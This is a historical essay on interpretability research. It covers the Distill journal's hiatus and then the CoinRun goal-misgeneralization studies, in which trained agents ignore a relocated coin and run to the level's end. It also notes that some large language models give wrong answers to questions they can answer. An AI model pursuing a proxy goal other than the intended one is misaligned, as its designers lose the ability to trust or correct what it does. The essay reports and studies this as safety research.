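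By August 2018 Distill had published only 12 papers, but its editors were already overloaded. They were volunteers who edited on top of their normal research jobs, and most authors lacked some of the skills, especially in design, that a Distill article required. According to an editorial (Distill, 2018), editors could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article. They then had to decide whether to accept articles they had helped write, and some authors got slow and indecisive reviews as a result. The journal dropped its policy of mentoring authors and added a procedure for bringing in outside editors when there was a conflict of interest.

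On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus, which they said they might extend indefinitely. They explained the decision in *Distill Hiatus* (2021), an essay that Olah and Cammarata drafted with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. Several volunteers had burned out, and the editors thought the journal's conflicting goals were partly to blame.

The worst conflict was still between helping authors and judging them. Editors had spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, which they compare to writing a short article of their own. Their advice often came too late because the author had already settled the article's foundations. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the author offered them co-authorship, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently.

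Some critics also saw it as a kind of corruption that Distill's editors published in their own journal. Editors wrote a sizable share of its papers because few people made interactive articles at all. The CoinRun article's five authors, for example, included both founding editors.

Distill's rules barred editors from taking part in the review of their own papers. An outside acting editor, at arm's length from the authors, had to handle the review. This safeguard was reasonable but limited, because the journal's editors chose the acting editor. The hiatus essay defended editors' articles as valuable to readers, but its writers had held back several of them to avoid the appearance of corruption.

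The editors had also stopped believing that a journal was needed. In their experience, liberal institutions took good interactive work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones did not, even when a journal published it. They now thought the main obstacles for authors were the effort and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills required. According to the journal's guidance, an article often took more than 100 hours. The editors recommended self-publication for most articles and left Distill's template free for anyone to use. They considered handing the journal to other people, but decided they would rather preserve it as it was than let its quality decline.

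The essay does not mention the split at OpenAI, and the editors had described several of the problems it discusses more than two years before the split. Starting a company probably left Olah with less time for volunteer editing, but the journal might well have stopped anyway.

Papers already under review could still go ahead. The last issue listed in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* is number 9 of the 2021 volume. Distill has not resumed since, and its home page still carried a notice of an indefinite hiatus in November 2026.

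### Where the research went next

At Anthropic, Olah turned to language models. In December 2021 the company's interpretability researchers began publishing on their own website, Transformer Circuits Thread, much as Distill's editors had recommended five months earlier. They write that the Distill series inspired them to try to reverse engineer transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, into programs people can understand. Carter later joined them. By April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* listed Carter, Olah, Henighan and Adam Jermyn as authors.

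In 2021, Olah explained the choice of large models by arguing that they were more or less inevitable and had problems that smaller models did not. For instance, some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Olah also argued that safety researchers who had to wait for other people's models would be about one to three years behind.

This fits the CoinRun article, in which Olah and his coauthors wrote that large neural networks were the most likely basis for very capable AI and that they wanted interpretability research whose lessons might carry over to larger networks. Anthropic's researchers have kept to language models since. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), for example, they report representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect its behavior.

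OpenAI also returned to interpretability. In 2023, a group that included Cammarata and Goh used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. This automated the labeling that Hilton and colleagues had done by hand.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), an OpenAI team trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. The circuits are often simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. The CoinRun researchers had also simplified their network to make it easier to read, but they hoped that in the long run nobody would have to train models differently to make them interpretable.

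According to the team's summary of its 2025 paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, weight-sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so developers will probably never train leading models this way. The team therefore also tried to link a sparse model to an ordinary one, layer by layer, so that people could study the sparse model instead of the ordinary one. The results were only preliminary.

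By 2023 at least four of the five authors had stayed in interpretability or returned to it, but they worked on language models rather than agents. Nobody involved seems to have said in public that the split ended the work on agents, or that the work had failed. *200 COP in MI* lists the CoinRun article as a motivating paper for new research on RL. The split is still a plausible reason the work ended, because Olah had guided the project. But his interest was moving to large models, so the work might have ended even if the team had stayed together. The authors had put the weights of their trained agents online, so people outside OpenAI could continue the work.

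## The same agent ignores the coin when it is moved

Within months, one group used those weights and found a behavior the article had missed. In June 2021, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, by jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021), described a version of CoinRun in which the coin could be anywhere in the level. OpenAI's published agent ran to the right-hand end of the level and collected the coin only if it bumped into it on the way.

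Koch and Lauro Langosco had done the work with Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey at AI Safety Camp, a research program. They wanted a real example of a failure that alignment researchers had often discussed but nobody had demonstrated. An agent that fails this way stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The group first called this an objective robustness failure. Rohin Shah, who had advised them, proposed the name goal misgeneralization, and they adopted it in the conference version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022).

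### Moving the coin

The group trained its own agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps, with the coin always next to the wall at the far right. It then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and showed an agent that reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent.

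Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization so that merely clumsy failures don't count. Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states and actions in one run. $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of that sequence averaged over many rewards that an agent might be trying to maximize. $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over many fixed rules for choosing actions, whether or not they serve any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

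$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

so that a goal explains the behavior better than an arbitrary rule does. The researchers calculated these probabilities only for a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on how the agents behaved.

An agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects means little without a comparison. Armstrong and colleagues tested their agent on 50,000 altered levels, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that switched at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The program did nothing to avoid hazards, so the agent may have scored 3.63 percentage points higher only because it survived longer.

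Making the coin invisible gives a fairer comparison. Shah, Varma and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and their agents earned nearly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so it may have attracted them slightly.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the training levels. Moving it in 2% of those levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares helped more. Adam Shimi, a commenter on the 2021 post, read the post's graph as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose.

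Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the last 20% of every training level, and the resulting agents collected coins anywhere in the level. Their training set contained almost 100 million levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, but agents that had only seen coins at the very end still ignored them elsewhere.

This complicates the case for varied training. The variety in CoinRun's layouts, which Hilton and colleagues linked to readable features, doesn't separate the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves, so it isn't competent enough elsewhere to pursue any goal.

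How much variety it takes depends on the game. The group also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner. They trained other agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, and those agents still used the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large.

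These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they don't measure how often it does, because the researchers altered the games to provoke it. Shah and colleagues give the same caveat about many of their own examples.

### The article's tools on the altered levels

The behavior of OpenAI's agent was puzzling because "Understanding RL Vision" had shown that seeing the coin raised the agent's estimate of its chance of success. Koch and Langosco's group therefore applied the article's tools to the levels where the coin had been moved, with some help from Hilton.

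They first looked at which objects raised the value estimate. The coin had received positive attribution on ordinary levels, but it generally received none on the altered levels.

They then extracted new features from frames of the altered levels. The article had found one feature that clearly detected coins. Several of the new features had example patches with many coins, but some of these patches also contained buzzsaws or colored ground, and no feature picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. The group called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed to respond to the coin in some way, but they couldn't tell how.

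Finally, they plotted the value estimate over one full run. It may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the wall at the far right came into reach. Koch and Langosco considered this the clearest of their three results.

Hilton replied in the comments that there was "no doubt" the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he had several reservations about how the group had used the tools:

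- OpenAI had trained the agent on the original CoinRun, whereas the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which has no velocity squares. The frames were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the group may have realized. This could matter for the coin feature in particular, because it also responded to one of the squares.
- The group had used the altered levels both to select the features and to measure attribution. The original coin feature might still have received some attribution there, but too little for the method to select it. Hilton suggested selecting features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on altered ones.
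- If the coin feature did matter less, there were two possible reasons. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might make less use of the response. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.
- Example patches show only the strongest responses. Coins can therefore appear in most of a feature's patches even if the feature gives them little weight.

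These objections weaken the results on attribution and features much more than they weaken the graph of the value estimate, which did not depend on selecting features. The graph's weakness was that it covered only one run.

Langosco and colleagues made up for this in the 2022 paper with larger tests on their own agents. The coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate (n = 950). They also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, to see whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right. It went through the wall in all 114 trials.

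They concluded that the two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the value function responding to the end of the level and the policy moving right. Even a correct explanation of the value estimate would therefore have given the wrong account of what the policy was doing.

### Why the original analysis could not tell the two goals apart

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin and the final wall always appear together. Hilton and colleagues' toy example, in which a network can split a 2% rise in value as 1% + 1% or as 3% − 1%, therefore applies to the agent's goal as well as to the sign of an attribution. A network that gave the coin nothing and the wall 2% would fit the ordinary levels just as well. The differences appear only when the two objects are apart:

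| Coin + wall | Both in view | Coin only | Wall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% + 1% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| 3% − 1% | +2% | +3% | −1% |
| 0% + 2% | +2% | 0% | +2% |

Training covered only the "both in view" column, so it did not favor one row over another. Attribution might still show which row described a particular network, and on ordinary levels it gave the coin positive credit.

But a real network might not simply add the effects of the two objects. Suppose the value rises only when a coin and a wall appear side by side, as in a function that multiplies two activations. Integrated gradients would then split the credit equally between them. Without the wall, the output would be zero and the coin would get no credit. The coin would therefore get positive credit on every ordinary level, but not once it was moved away from the wall. This may be part of what happened in CoinRun, though Hilton's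 reservations allow for other explanations.

Another, simpler reason to separate the value function from the policy is that they have different tasks. The value function has to predict reward, and a coin on the screen is a useful sign that the level is nearly over. The policy only has to choose moves, and on ordinary levels moving right while avoiding hazards always leads to the coin. A network could therefore detect coins accurately and use them to predict success, but ignore them when choosing moves. The article's method can also be applied to the policy's outputs, but Hilton and colleagues concentrated on the value function.

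The researchers' weight edits tested how the policy handled hazards, but not the coin. Since they had already built a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, one with invisible coins would probably have taken little extra work. If the agent had still completed nearly every level, they would have known that it didn't need to see the coin. But somebody would still have had to move the coin to find out what the agent would do when the coin and the wall were in different places.

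### Later work on goals and plans

Sharkey and others continued with CoinRun and tried to explain the agent's actions rather than its value estimate. Sharkey presented the work in a set of slides, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, and an unfinished draft, *Saliency as causality*, describes the method in more detail. An agent's actions change what it sees next, and ordinary attribution cannot follow an effect through the game. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate CoinRun and put the agent inside it. Because the imitation is a neural network, they could trace an action back through both the agent and the earlier frames.

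In one example, the agent jumped over a buzzsaw, and the method attributed the jump partly to the buzzsaw and partly to a direction in the agent's memory that represented buzzsaws. The researchers then swapped this direction with the one for boxes, which are safe to land on. After the swap, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, but the draft has a placeholder where the statistics should be.

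This was closer to what the CoinRun case required, because it explained what the agent did. But the draft includes no test that separates the coin from the wall. A simulator trained on ordinary levels would presumably also show them together, so the method might well have had the same ambiguity.

The maze agents made a better subject, since researchers could easily put the cheese in different places. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and could partly steer the agent by changing the activations in those channels. This is a more direct way to study a goal than attribution to the value function. But anyone could have found that the CoinRun agent runs past the coin by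 moving the coin, without looking inside the network.

Other methods describe an agent's situation or its plans. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) gave agents for CoinRun and three similar games a module that sorts game states into groups with similar meaning. Fifteen people watched clips from the other three games and mostly agreed that the groups were interpretable. On ordinary CoinRun levels, though, approaching the coin and approaching the final wall are the same situation, so grouping states would not separate them. Ninja, one of the other games, has the same ambiguity because its reward is a mushroom at the far right.

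*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that agents playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban make plans internally. Earlier studies had mostly inferred such reasoning from behavior alone. The paper also reports evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but leaves open whether agents in general learn to plan. If researchers could read an agent's plan, they could see where it was heading before it got there. In ordinary CoinRun, however, a plan to reach the coin and a plan to reach the wall follow the same route.

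It may be possible to predict an agent's goals from its training instead. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, testing 276 pairs in 100 mazes each. The choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

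These agents usually relied more on shape than on color. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time (n = 102), which suggests there is no simple rule for which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young built a model that uses an agent's training history to predict its choices with good accuracy. The model compares objects with other objects, so it would need an extension to cover CoinRun, where the alternatives were an object and a direction.

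They also found that agents learned to value a new feature less if the goal already had a feature they valued. Something similar may have happened in CoinRun. An agent that learns early that moving right earns the reward has little to gain from also learning to seek the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal after training. Their agent explored 50 altered levels without receiving any reward, and their algorithm produced two guesses about the original reward, that it was for reaching the end or that it was for getting the coin. A person looked at an image typical of each guess and chose the right one. After further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of altered levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two guesses, without the person's answer, reached 65.42%. The algorithm needs levels in which the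 coin has already moved, and it is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes to change how training selects levels. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\ell$ is the gap between the best achievable result and the policy's own result:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \ell) - V(\pi, \ell)$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward on that level. Suppose the coin moves in one level in 1,000, and an agent that ignores it fails half of those levels. Its average success rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points, so training for average reward does little to correct it. Its regret on the altered levels is large, so a method designed to minimize the greatest regret will concentrate on them.

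The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the greatest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy. They could have helped in CoinRun only if the level generator had been able to move the coin, because on the levels OpenAI used, an agent that ignored the coin had no more regret than one that sought it.
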